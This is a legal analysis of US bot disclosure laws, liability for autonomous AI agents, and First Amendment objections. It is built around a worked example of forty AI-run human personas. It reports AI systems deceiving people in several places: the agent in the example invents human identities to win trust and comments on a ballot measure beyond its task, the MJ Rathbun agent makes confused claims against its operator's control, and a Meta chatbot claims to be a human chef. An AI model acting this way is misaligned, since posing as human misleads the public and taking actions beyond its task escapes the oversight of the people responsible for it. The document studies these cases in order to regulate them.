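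Researchers tested persistence by asking an agent to build a small web server with a login system while the test environment removed files, broke permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced its goal with an easier one and hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. The result supports the claim that agents pursue the goals people give them, but it has less to do with deception because the agent had nobody to deceive.

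Most of these factors are present in variant B. The agent chose the personas itself, kept them up for a year and used human faces and friendly conversation to gain trust. Running and cooking are not high-risk subjects, but a court that accepted the approach would probably still attribute the deception in the sales posts to the company. Ordinary agency law supports the same result, because a principal who gives an agent wide discretion bears more of the risk of how the agent uses it. Whether the ballot comments can also be attributed to the company depends on whether they served the sales goal. They probably did if the measure would tax running shoes. If it concerned a school bond, the comments fell outside the agent's task, and the company would have a good argument that they were not made on its behalf.

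In variant C the principal is the hobbyist, and the outcome depends on the hobbyist's instructions, which may have been a single careless line. If the hobbyist told the agent to build an audience and make some money, the recommendations fall within the task, and a court could attribute their purpose to the hobbyist. If the task was only to chat about running, the recommendations fall outside it. A court could therefore treat someone who forgot about a program as a deliberate deceiver, which is hard to reconcile with a statute written for fraud.

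Gervais and Nay reject the objection that attribution makes AI systems into legal persons under another name. They argue that it applies to one doctrine at a time, keeps responsibility with humans and gives the system no rights. Their reply is sound, but section 17941 presents a harder problem. When an employer answers for a salesman's lie, the salesman intended to lie, and the law attributes his intent to the employer. With an AI agent, a court would first have to treat the software's behaviour as an intention and then attribute that intention to someone else. Established agency law covers only the second step. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be a legal agent. A court could still take both steps, but judges tend to give statutes that penalise speech a narrow reading.

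MJ Rathbun itself objected to holding operators responsible. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little beyond adding a note to an agent's prompt. Shambaugh found the comment confused, and in it the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. The agent was also wrong about control, because the operator could have rewritten the soul document, revoked the agent's accounts or shut it down at any time, which is more power than any employer has over an employee. That control supports holding operators responsible, though it does not show that any particular operator meant to deceive.

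### Objective standards in place of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) hold that today's AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They warn that if liability depends on intent, people may escape it by using an AI program. They propose two remedies, so that nobody owes a lower duty because they replaced a human agent with software. The first is for courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second applies where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, and would make liability depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

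Gervais and Nay cite this essay as an example of the view that AI systems cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always trace to a human. The disagreement is smaller than that suggests, because presuming that a program intends foreseeable results is itself a way of attributing intent, and both pairs of authors want the human or company to pay.

Under a standard of reasonable care, the company in variant B would be liable for the deceptive sales posts. It could easily have told the agent to label every account as automated and checked the accounts now and then, but it did neither. It would probably be liable for the ballot comments too, if a reasonable company would have expected an agent that was free to discuss anything to end up discussing politics. The hobbyist in variant C would probably also be liable, since Ayres and Balkin hold people responsible for failing to supervise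 their agents properly, and the hobbyist did not supervise the agent at all.

Section 17941 requires intent, and a court that substituted reasonable care would be rewriting the statute. Ayres and Balkin describe what the law should be, so their proposal is mainly for legislators. Some legislators have since drafted bot laws without an intent requirement.

Holding operators liable could also deter lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin discuss *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to prove something about the speaker's state of mind, because it feared that people would otherwise censor themselves to avoid liability. Ayres and Balkin answer that an AI program cannot be frightened into silence. But its operator can be, because the operator would have to pay. Someone who runs a harmless satirical bot might shut it down because they could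 not afford to argue about what was reasonable. Ayres and Balkin largely keep the ordinary rules of defamation for a human who prompts a model and publishes the result, so this worry mostly concerns operators who never see what their agents post.

California's False Advertising Law already applies a standard of reasonable care to commercial posts. In variant B, a prosecutor could use it against the sales posts without proving that anyone meant to deceive, but it does not cover the comments on the ballot measure.

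California also relies on foreseeability in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The state alleges, according to the Los Angeles Times, that an attack by the company's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under this theory, the state would have to show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, but not that anyone there wanted it. If the theory succeeds, prosecutors could try similar arguments under general law against a company like the one in variant B. It would not help them under section 17941, because a company can foresee a deception without intending it.

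### Assembly Bill 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm alleged in a lawsuit. The law took effect in January 2026. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Assembly Bill 316 makes the most difference in negligence cases. Suppose a customer in variant B loses money because of a false recommendation and sues the company for failing to supervise its agent. Without the new law, the company might argue that the agent broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the loss by unexpectedly inventing customers. The law prevents the company from relying on the agent's autonomy in that way, but the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

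Section 17941 is different because the prosecutor has to prove intent. Until the prosecutor offers evidence that the company intended to mislead people, the company needs no defence and can point to the lack of evidence without mentioning autonomy. The prosecutor still has to prove intent under a rule that limits what defendants may argue, though the prosecutor might object that "nobody here decided this" is the forbidden argument in different words. A court would need clearer wording before concluding that the legislature had removed the intent requirement from another statute.

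Assembly Bill 316 is also an awkward fit for public enforcement. It refers to harm to the plaintiff, but a state lawyer seeking civil penalties for a breach of section 17941 might not allege that the state was harmed. In variant C, the bill would help someone who sued the hobbyist for negligence, because the hobbyist could not argue in defense that the agent had acted alone. It would still not make the hobbyist's inattention count as intent to deceive.

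### Agents that must obey the law, and operators nobody can find

All these approaches involve finding a responsible human after the event. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers instead build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their principals tell them to. They argue that the law could impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. In variant B, the safeguard would operate while the agent was choosing names and faces, whatever the company had intended.

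Such an agent could still deceive people in ways the law permits. An agent that obeyed section 17941 to the letter could run forty undisclosed human personas for years, provided that it told no lies about the products it recommended. It would also have to judge its own purposes, since the statute makes a post's legality depend on its purpose. Another objection to placing responsibility on an AI system, raised by Gervais and Nay, is that nobody can meaningfully punish, deter or shame it. The law would therefore also have to require humans to use only law-abiding agents, and a hobbyist with an openly released model could ignore that requirement. Rathbun's soul document mentioned no law except the First Amendment.

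The economist Shruti Rajagopalan is more concerned with cases where there is no human to sue. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* sorts deployments by whether one firm built and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or neither can be identified. Rajagopalan tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against each situation. All five fail in the third, because each needs someone to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not help, because it would have no representative or assets, and there would be no way to make it stop.

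Shambaugh was in roughly that position for six days. The operator came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous, so even a strong legal claim would have had no named defendant. Variant C could easily end the same way if the hobbyist had paid for a server under a false name.

Rajagopalan proposes rules modeled on those for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, proof that someone could pay for damage, records covering their whole working life, and a means of suspension. The most important weakness in the comparison is that agents are easier to hide. An aircraft needs a runway, where officials can check its papers, while an agent needs only a rented computer and some accounts. Any system of agent identifiers also has to deal with the fact that the operators whom victims most need to find are the least likely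 to register. Even a perfect register would only help a prosecutor using section 17941 in variant C identify a hobbyist who had never meant to deceive anybody.

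## Later US bills and laws on bot disclosure

Since California's bot law took effect in 2019, other states have passed disclosure laws that apply even if nobody meant to deceive. These laws avoid the main difficulty in applying California's law to an autonomous agent, which is showing intent to deceive. However, most of them protect people who use a company's own chatbot, and they probably don't help someone who encounters an artificial account in a social media thread. California's Assembly Bill 410 would have helped in that situation, but it stalled in August 2025.

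### Assembly Bill 410

Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025. The version that the California Legislature published in April would have added three duties to the 2019 ban on deceptive bots. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it:

- disclosed that it was a bot and not a human being when it first communicated with a person
- answered truthfully if that person later asked what it was
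- did not attempt to mislead people about its identity.

The duties applied whether or not a sale or vote was involved, and regardless of what the operator knew or intended. The second duty matters because a chatbot can contradict its own label. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes WIRED magazine on its tests of Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi. A notice in the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Max claimed to be a private chef when WIRED asked whether it was an AI.

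The bill redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human, and whose posts are substantially all produced by generative AI. This would have left out obviously artificial characters, such as cartoons in video games. It would also have left out accounts that run on simple scripts, which the 2019 law covers.

The word "autonomously" created a larger gap. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), Wilson agreed to add the word so that the bill would exempt bots with some human oversight. The bill set no minimum for that oversight, so a company might have tried to avoid the requirements by having an employee skim its agent's posts every morning.

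AB 410 would also have repealed the clause that exempts the service providers of online platforms from any duty. The committee's staff took this to mean only that a platform that used bots to communicate would have to disclose them like anyone else. The bill did not require platforms to look for other people's bots. The attorney general, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers could have sought an injunction or a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

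In the forty-account example, AB 410 would have treated variants A, B and C almost identically. Each account would have had to disclose from the first day, when it was still discussing lentil soup, regardless of whether the company or the hobbyist knew about the personas. If each account had failed to disclose to 500 Californians and a court had counted each person as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million, even for the hobbyist.

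The bill did not specify whether a bot communicates with everyone who sees its posts in a feed or only with those who reply. A label beside the account's name on every post would probably have met the bill's requirement under either interpretation.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0. Microsoft supported it, and no opponent had registered with that committee in time. On 18 August the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, for bills that may cost the state money, and held it there on 29 August. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) gives no reason, and the committee seldom explains such decisions.

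The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410* (2025) raises concerns only about cost. Staff thought new lawsuits might be expensive for the courts, where an eight-hour day costs about $10,500, but could not estimate how many there would be. The state Department of Justice expected no significant cost from the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had told the Assembly that requiring all bots to disclose themselves, rather than only malicious ones, would violate the First Amendment. It is not known whether this influenced the senators.

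### What California passed instead

The legislature did not revive AB 410 before its session ended on 31 August 2026. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) lists more than twenty AI and privacy bills that passed, but not AB 410. The closest replacement is Assembly Bill 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. These businesses must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

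The act's definition of customer service includes serving prospective customers in connection with a sale. If a follower asked one of the forty accounts what size running shoe to order, a prosecutor could argue that its reply was customer service. But the act also requires a way for customers to reach a human employee, which makes sense only for a service the business runs openly, so a court would probably not apply the act to accounts that pretend to have no connection with the company.

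Senate Bill 1159, signed two days later, prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human being contacted a government agency, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, from Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office, cites reports that public relations firms had sent officials thousands of emails at a time, some in the names of real residents. The law would apply if the company had its agent email a city council under forty invented names, but not if the accounts only posted on a social network.

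Assembly Bill 1736, signed in July 2026, does not mention AI and may be more useful. It forbids companies that employ lobbyists from trying to create a fictitious appearance of public support for proposed legislative or administrative action, according to *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), a report to California's campaign finance regulator. A company with a lobbyist would risk breaking this law if it had forty fake residents praise a bill pending in the state legislature. The law probably does not cover comments on a ballot measure, which voters decide.

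### General disclosure laws in other states

New Jersey's law is the most likely to apply to the forty accounts. The bill originally used California's wording, including the conditions about knowingly deceiving someone about content, but a marked-up version shows that legislators struck those conditions out. Under the enacted law (New Jersey Legislature, 2019), a person who uses a bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate must disclose it clearly at the start of the communication. The same duty applies when the bot solicits support for a candidate, a party or a public question in an election.

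The law firm Cooley's guide *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes the New Jersey and California laws together as bans on knowingly deceiving consumers. That description fits the earlier New Jersey bill but not the final text.

The accurate post about the running shoes' weight and price may be lawful in California, but in New Jersey the operator must still disclose the bot. The company would therefore be liable there for the undisclosed sales posts in both variants A and B. The hobbyist in variant C could argue that an unpaid recommendation nobody commissioned is not advertising.

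It is less clear that the law covers the posts about the ballot measure, because it refers to soliciting support, which may not include urging people to vote no. It is also unclear whether eleven months of friendly posts are "in connection with" a later sale. That phrase is broader than California's purpose requirement, so a prosecutor with evidence of a plan would have a reasonable case. When the proposal was still a bill, New Jersey Assembly Democrats described penalties of $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later offence.

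Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act, in force since September 2025, requires businesses that use an AI chatbot to communicate with consumers to disclose it if a reasonable consumer could not tell the chatbot from a person. The act might cover the forty accounts once they start recommending the product, if a court accepted that a social media persona is a chatbot. It would be harder to apply to the months when the accounts only discuss running.

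Utah narrowed its general law in 2025. As Cooley explains, a business's chatbot must now disclose that it is AI only when a consumer asks directly or the interaction is "high-risk". Disclosure on request does little to protect followers of a convincing persona, because they have no reason to ask. Utah has a stricter law for mental health chatbots, which must disclose before first use, when asked, and again when someone returns after more than seven days away. A similar reminder could help people who deal with a persona for months. Utah's general law is due to expire in July 2027.

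Colorado's 2024 AI law included a duty to tell consumers when they were interacting with a chatbot, even if the system was not high-risk. In August 2025 the governor signed a bill postponing the AI law until 30 June 2026, and the law firm Cooley noted that lawmakers might amend it again. Colorado has also passed a companion chatbot law, which takes effect in 2027.

| Law | Is intent to deceive needed? | What triggers the duty | Who must disclose | Who enforces it |
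|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, 2019 | Yes | Deception about content, for a sale or a vote | Person using the bot | Public lawyers, or people who lost money, through another statute |
| New Jersey bot law, 2019 | No | Selling, advertising or seeking support in an election | Person using the bot | State authorities |
| Utah general law, as amended in 2025 | No | A consumer asks, or the interaction is high-risk | Business using the AI | State authorities |
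| Maine chatbot law, 2025 | No | A reasonable consumer could not tell | Business using the chatbot | The state, and consumers in limited cases |
| California companion law, 2026 | No | A reasonable person would be misled | Companion chatbot's operator | Injured users |
| California customer service law, signed in 2026 | No | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Business with revenue above $500 million | Public prosecutors |
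| Colorado companion law, from 2027 | No | Conversation with a covered chatbot | Chatbot's provider | Attorney general |
| Washington companion law, from 2027 | No | Any interaction with a companion chatbot | Whoever offers or controls access to it | Attorney general and injured consumers |

### Companion chatbot laws

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to for company or emotional support. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws about them, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most also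 include protections for minors.

Washington's House Bill 2225 has some of the strictest rules. It requires disclosure in every case, while California's companion chatbot law requires it only if a reasonable person would be misled, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the chatbot's operator must make the disclosure at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it, or every hour for users it knows are minors. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

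Under Washington's law, the operator must not let the chatbot use certain techniques to hold a minor's attention, such as feigning loneliness when the user wants to leave. The operator must also publish its procedure for dealing with self-harm and how many times it referred users to crisis services in the past year. Consumers can sue, and a court can triple their damages up to $25,000, according to Buckley (2026), in *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*.

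These rules are written for people who open an app to talk to a chatbot. HB 2225 defines an operator as whoever "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot. The company in the forty-account example sends its agent into conversations that other people are already having. It doesn't offer anyone a chatbot, and those people don't know one is there. The three-hourly reminders would also be hard to apply to a thread that people read and answer over a week.

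A follower could still argue that an AI-run account is a companion chatbot, because the law defines the term broadly. It covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. An account that asks in June about the knee injury a follower mentioned in March fits this description. The law exempts bots used only for business purposes such as customer service, but not if they sustain a relationship and are likely to provoke an emotional response. IAPP's *A View from DC* (2026), a column from a privacy professionals' association, warns that companies using chatbots to build brand loyalty may unintentionally come under the law.

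The follower's argument is strongest for private messages, where the account talks to one person over a long period, and much weaker for public posts. If the law applied to the forty accounts, the company would have to publish a suicide prevention procedure for its running personas, which suggests that the legislature wasn't thinking of accounts like these. The legislature's findings also contrast companion chatbots with social media platforms.

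The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Oregon's definition as narrower than California's or Washington's. Tobey and colleagues find broader wording in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover bots that simulate human conversation even if they do not sustain a relationship. That wording makes it easier to show that a persona is a covered bot, but a follower would still have to show that the company was providing it to users. All five states also have exceptions for chatbots used for business purposes.

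### Fake reviews and fake followers

A federal rule on advertising covers much of what the forty accounts do in the twelfth month, whether a human or a machine writes the posts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect in October 2024. It prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a testimonial that misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. FTC staff explain that a testimonial is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone who has used the product. A social media post can be a testimonial.

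If an invented runner says the shoes got her through her first marathon, the testimonial is false because she does not exist. The accurate post about the shoes' weight and price could also break the rule if followers took it as a customer's recommendation. The rule therefore closes part of the gap in California's bot law.

The FTC drafted the rule to avoid prohibiting virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products. If the audience knows a character is invented, she does not mislead anyone about whether she exists. FTC staff also say the rule does not cover reviewers who misstate their opinion, for instance by claiming to like something they dislike. The staff appear to assume a real reviewer, so their answer would not help the company much.

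In variant A the company would clearly be liable. In variant B a court would have to decide whether the company had "written" what its agent posted, but this would be easier than finding that it intended to deceive. But courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations, so a company that did not know about the personas might avoid a fine. The hobbyist in variant C is probably not liable because this part of the rule applies to businesses. Private individuals cannot sue under the rule, and it does not cover the comments on the ballot measure.

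Another part of the rule, the FTC's *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024), prohibits anyone from buying or procuring fake indicators that materially misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake. Indicators such as followers, likes, shares and comments count as fake if they come from bots or from supposedly personal accounts with no real individual behind them, as the law firm BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* explains.

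If the forty accounts followed the company's official page and liked its posts, those followers and likes would be fake. The company might argue that it did not buy or procure them because its own agent produced them, though "procure" could well include getting them from an agent. Ignorance would be no defence if the company should have known. But the follower counts of the forty fake runners and cooks are genuine, because the people who follow them are real.

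### Paid political posts

The FTC's rule does not apply to politics, where California has a separate law on paid posts. Since 2023, anyone paid by a campaign committee to post for or against a candidate or ballot measure has had to disclose the payment, but the state could not fine people who failed to do so. Assembly Bill 1130, signed on 19 September 2026, made the poster and the committee jointly liable for fines of up to $5,000 a post (Stan, 2026, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*). The bill followed reports that politicians were quietly paying influencers during the primary for governor.

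The duty applies only if a committee pays someone to post. No committee has paid anyone in the forty-account example, so AB 1130 does not apply to the comments on the ballot measure in any of the three variants. If a committee hired the company to run the accounts, the company would have to add a disclaimer to every post about the measure. If the committee ran the agent itself, it might not have paid anyone to post, and then only other campaign advertising rules could cover the accounts.

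The model disclaimer in GovBuddy's *AB 1130* (2026) states that "the author was paid by" the named committee. If a post by an invented local parent carried this disclaimer, readers would learn about the payment but still believe that the parent was real.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress has not overridden any of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, including those that might compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so a bot disclosure law could be a target.

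An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding them. In the order, the president also asked his advisers to draft such a law, but told them not to propose overriding state laws that protect children. Such an exception could preserve the parts of the companion chatbot laws that concern minors. New Jersey's bot law would be more vulnerable to being overridden because it protects buyers and voters of any age.

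## Free speech objections to bot disclosure in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, and this limits both state and federal bot disclosure laws. No court appears to have decided whether such a law is constitutional, so supporters and opponents argue from cases on other subjects, including pregnancy clinics, lawyers' advertisements and election deepfakes.

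Opponents make four claims:

- A bot's output is somebody's protected speech.
- Forcing a bot to disclose what it is changes its message.
- Enforcing the law exposes people who speak anonymously.
- Labels make it easier for platforms and governments to remove lawful speech.

Lamo and Calo make the most careful free speech case against bot disclosure laws in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They accept that bots do harm and that some disclosure duties are lawful, but think a duty on every bot would probably go too far. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, reaches the same conclusion and suggests California's 2019 law as a template because it covers only deception aimed at a sale or a vote.

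### Whether a bot's output is speech

Lamo and Calo separate the question of whether the First Amendment applies to bots from whether it defeats a particular law. They think it applies. The Supreme Court protected violent video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), so speech in a new medium can be protected. For speech to be protected, it also does not have to be original, and a programmer does not have to know what a bot will post next. EFF added in its letter of 21 May 2018 that courts have protected computer code itself as a form of expression.

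The main ruling on the other side is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let the suit continue. The company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", she wrote, in a passage that Courthouse News quotes. (An LLM is a large language model.)

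The ruling is narrow. According to a report on the Free Speech Center's site, Conway was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, stresses that letting a company raise its users' rights does not settle whether those rights cover a chatbot's output. FIRE, a free speech group that supported the company's position, calls the analysis cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, so it binds no other court.

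Later cases have not resolved the question. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google for defamation over false statements by its AI (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). Defamation law treats such output as a published statement, which is in tension with the idea that it is not speech. In another pending case, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI from claims that ChatGPT helped a mass shooter (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, 2026).

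Advocates of First Amendment protection for bots mostly argue that denying it would have bad consequences. EFF (2025) warns that the government could otherwise ban chatbots that criticise it, and Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, prefers protection to letting officials decide what an AI may say. This is a good reason to apply the First Amendment to bots, but a weaker reason to reject disclosure labels, because a labelled bot can still criticise anyone.

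### Whether a label changes the message

Courts are suspicious of laws that make people say things. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state services, including abortion. The Court held that a compulsory notice changes the content of speech. Laws that regulate content normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass this test, and the Court found that the clinic notice would fail even a milder one.

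The same law required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. That notice is closer to a bot label because it states a plain fact about the speaker. The Court rejected it too, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice ran to 29 words in as many as 13 languages. A state defending a bot law would therefore need evidence that undisclosed bots mislead people, and it should keep the label short.

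Businesses have less protection from compelled speech when they advertise. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, the government can compel a factual, uncontroversial disclosure in advertising if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

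Outside advertising, Lamo and Calo argue that uncertainty about who is speaking can be part of the message. They mention @MagicRealismBot, an account that posted odd story ideas and might or might not have been automated. They also describe an experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger that would not have worked if his Twitter bots had been labeled. The bots posed as black or white men and rebuked people who had used a racist slur. Rebukes from apparently white men with many followers reduced use of the slur most.

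The best recent support for this objection is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. California's Assembly Bill 2839 prohibited deceptive AI-made audio and video about candidates and elections, and allowed satire only with a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down, writing that requiring a disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". The disclaimer would often have filled the screen.

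Part of that reasoning concerns the disclaimer's size and would not apply to a one-word label. But Mendez also relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to compelled noncommercial disclosures, even when their purpose is transparency. This weakens the prediction in *I Smell a Bot*, the earlier Houston Law Review comment, that California's bot law would face a milder test.

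In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The comment argues that a bot label is less burdensome and identifies a speaker without altering a viewpoint, and this factual distinction is still persuasive. The forty personas in the running and cooking example also differ from @MagicRealismBot because the company hides their nature to make people trust them, and the concealment has no artistic purpose that a label would spoil.

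### Whether enforcement unmasks people

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the leading case on anonymity, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous campaign leaflets. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 because some of the leaflets she handed out against a school tax were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers".

A bot label does not reveal who runs an account, so it does not directly conflict with *McIntyre*. Lamo and Calo worry about investigations into whether an account is a bot. They imagine an account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who complains to a prosecutor that it must be a bot. The prosecutor can hardly check without finding out who runs it. A human critic would then lose their anonymity despite having broken no law. Platforms would also demand proof of identity, according to the Knight Institute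 essay, which would especially harm people who avoid using their legal names, such as domestic violence survivors.

Courts have procedures that reduce this danger. Under a test from the New Jersey case *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), which many courts have adapted for defamation suits, a plaintiff must notify the anonymous speaker, identify the offending statements and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm to the plaintiff against the loss of anonymity. A similar test would stop a politician who had only a suspicion. However, Lamo and Calo note that the Ninth Circuit gave anonymous reviewers on the employment site Glassdoor much less protection in 2017, when a grand jury wanted their names. Public prosecutors are the main enforcers of most bot laws, so the weaker protection may apply.

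This objection has become stronger since 2019. Lamo and Calo thought a person accused of being a bot could still prove they were human by holding a conversation, but warned that this would not last. Language models have now made that test nearly useless online. The best answer is a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are, which no bot law provides. In the meantime, courts may tolerate some checking by platforms. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined, on the evidence before it, to hold a California requirement to estimate users' ages invalid on its face, as Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports.

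### Whether labels lead to removal

Once every bot carries a label, anyone can search for bots and block them. Lamo and Calo fear that a foreign government could then order a platform to hide all automated criticism without working out which accounts are automated. The Knight Institute essay adds that many platforms' terms prohibit bots, so a label required by law could get an account deleted.

Lamo and Calo concede that this concern is more about free speech in general than about the First Amendment, which restricts American governments and not private companies. Platforms could also ban bots without a disclosure law. Some readers would want to filter bots out, and there is no obvious reason for the law to stop them.

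The objection has more legal force when a law requires platforms to do the labelling or removal. California dropped such duties from its 2018 bill, but Assembly Bill 2655, the companion to the deepfake law in *Kohls*, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what users post, according to the National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). This is an obstacle to the proposal in *I Smell a Bot* that future bot laws hold social networks responsible as well as users.

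California appealed in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The page's summary of the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief discusses only AB 2655, so the state may not have appealed the ruling on AB 2839. The Ninth Circuit had not decided the appeal by July 2026.

### Agents whose words no human chose

In 2018, EFF described bot output as human speech passed through a program. That description fits a bot that posts lines its programmer wrote, and it fits variant A of the forty-account example, where the company ordered the personas. It fits variant B less well, because the company set only a sales goal and nobody there chose or read the posts.

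The law professor Stuart Benjamin, whom Lamo and Calo cite, would end free speech protection when a machine acts so independently that its creators cannot be said to direct its message. Variant B comes close to that point. In a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, held that feeds built from users' own preferences reflect those users' interests and are not the platforms' speech, as Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains. By the same reasoning, an agent that adopts whatever opinions win followers may not be expressing the company's views.

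FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* argues that the human expression lies in the developer's choice of training data, instructions and filters. This argument helps a developer who wants a model to have a certain character. It is less helpful to the company in variant B, which made none of those choices, and the developer may not know that the personas exist. FIRE accepts, in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, that an agent acting in the world may raise different First Amendment questions from a chatbot that gives information.

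An operator who admits controlling a bot in order to claim free speech rights may also help prove an intent to deceive, as *I Smell a Bot* points out. The state can hardly attribute the posts to the company and then argue that the company said nothing. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, according to Techdirt's *9th circuit* page. But holding a person responsible for an act does not make the act that person's expression, so a court could still hold a company responsible for an agent's posts without treating them as the company's speech.

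Readers' rights could protect a bot's output even if nobody counts as its speaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court recognised their interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal. According to the National Constitution Center, Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that listeners have this right whatever the source of the speech. The mother replied that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, notes that her lawyers also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which an appeals court refused to consider whether a city had violated a talking cat's free speech rights.

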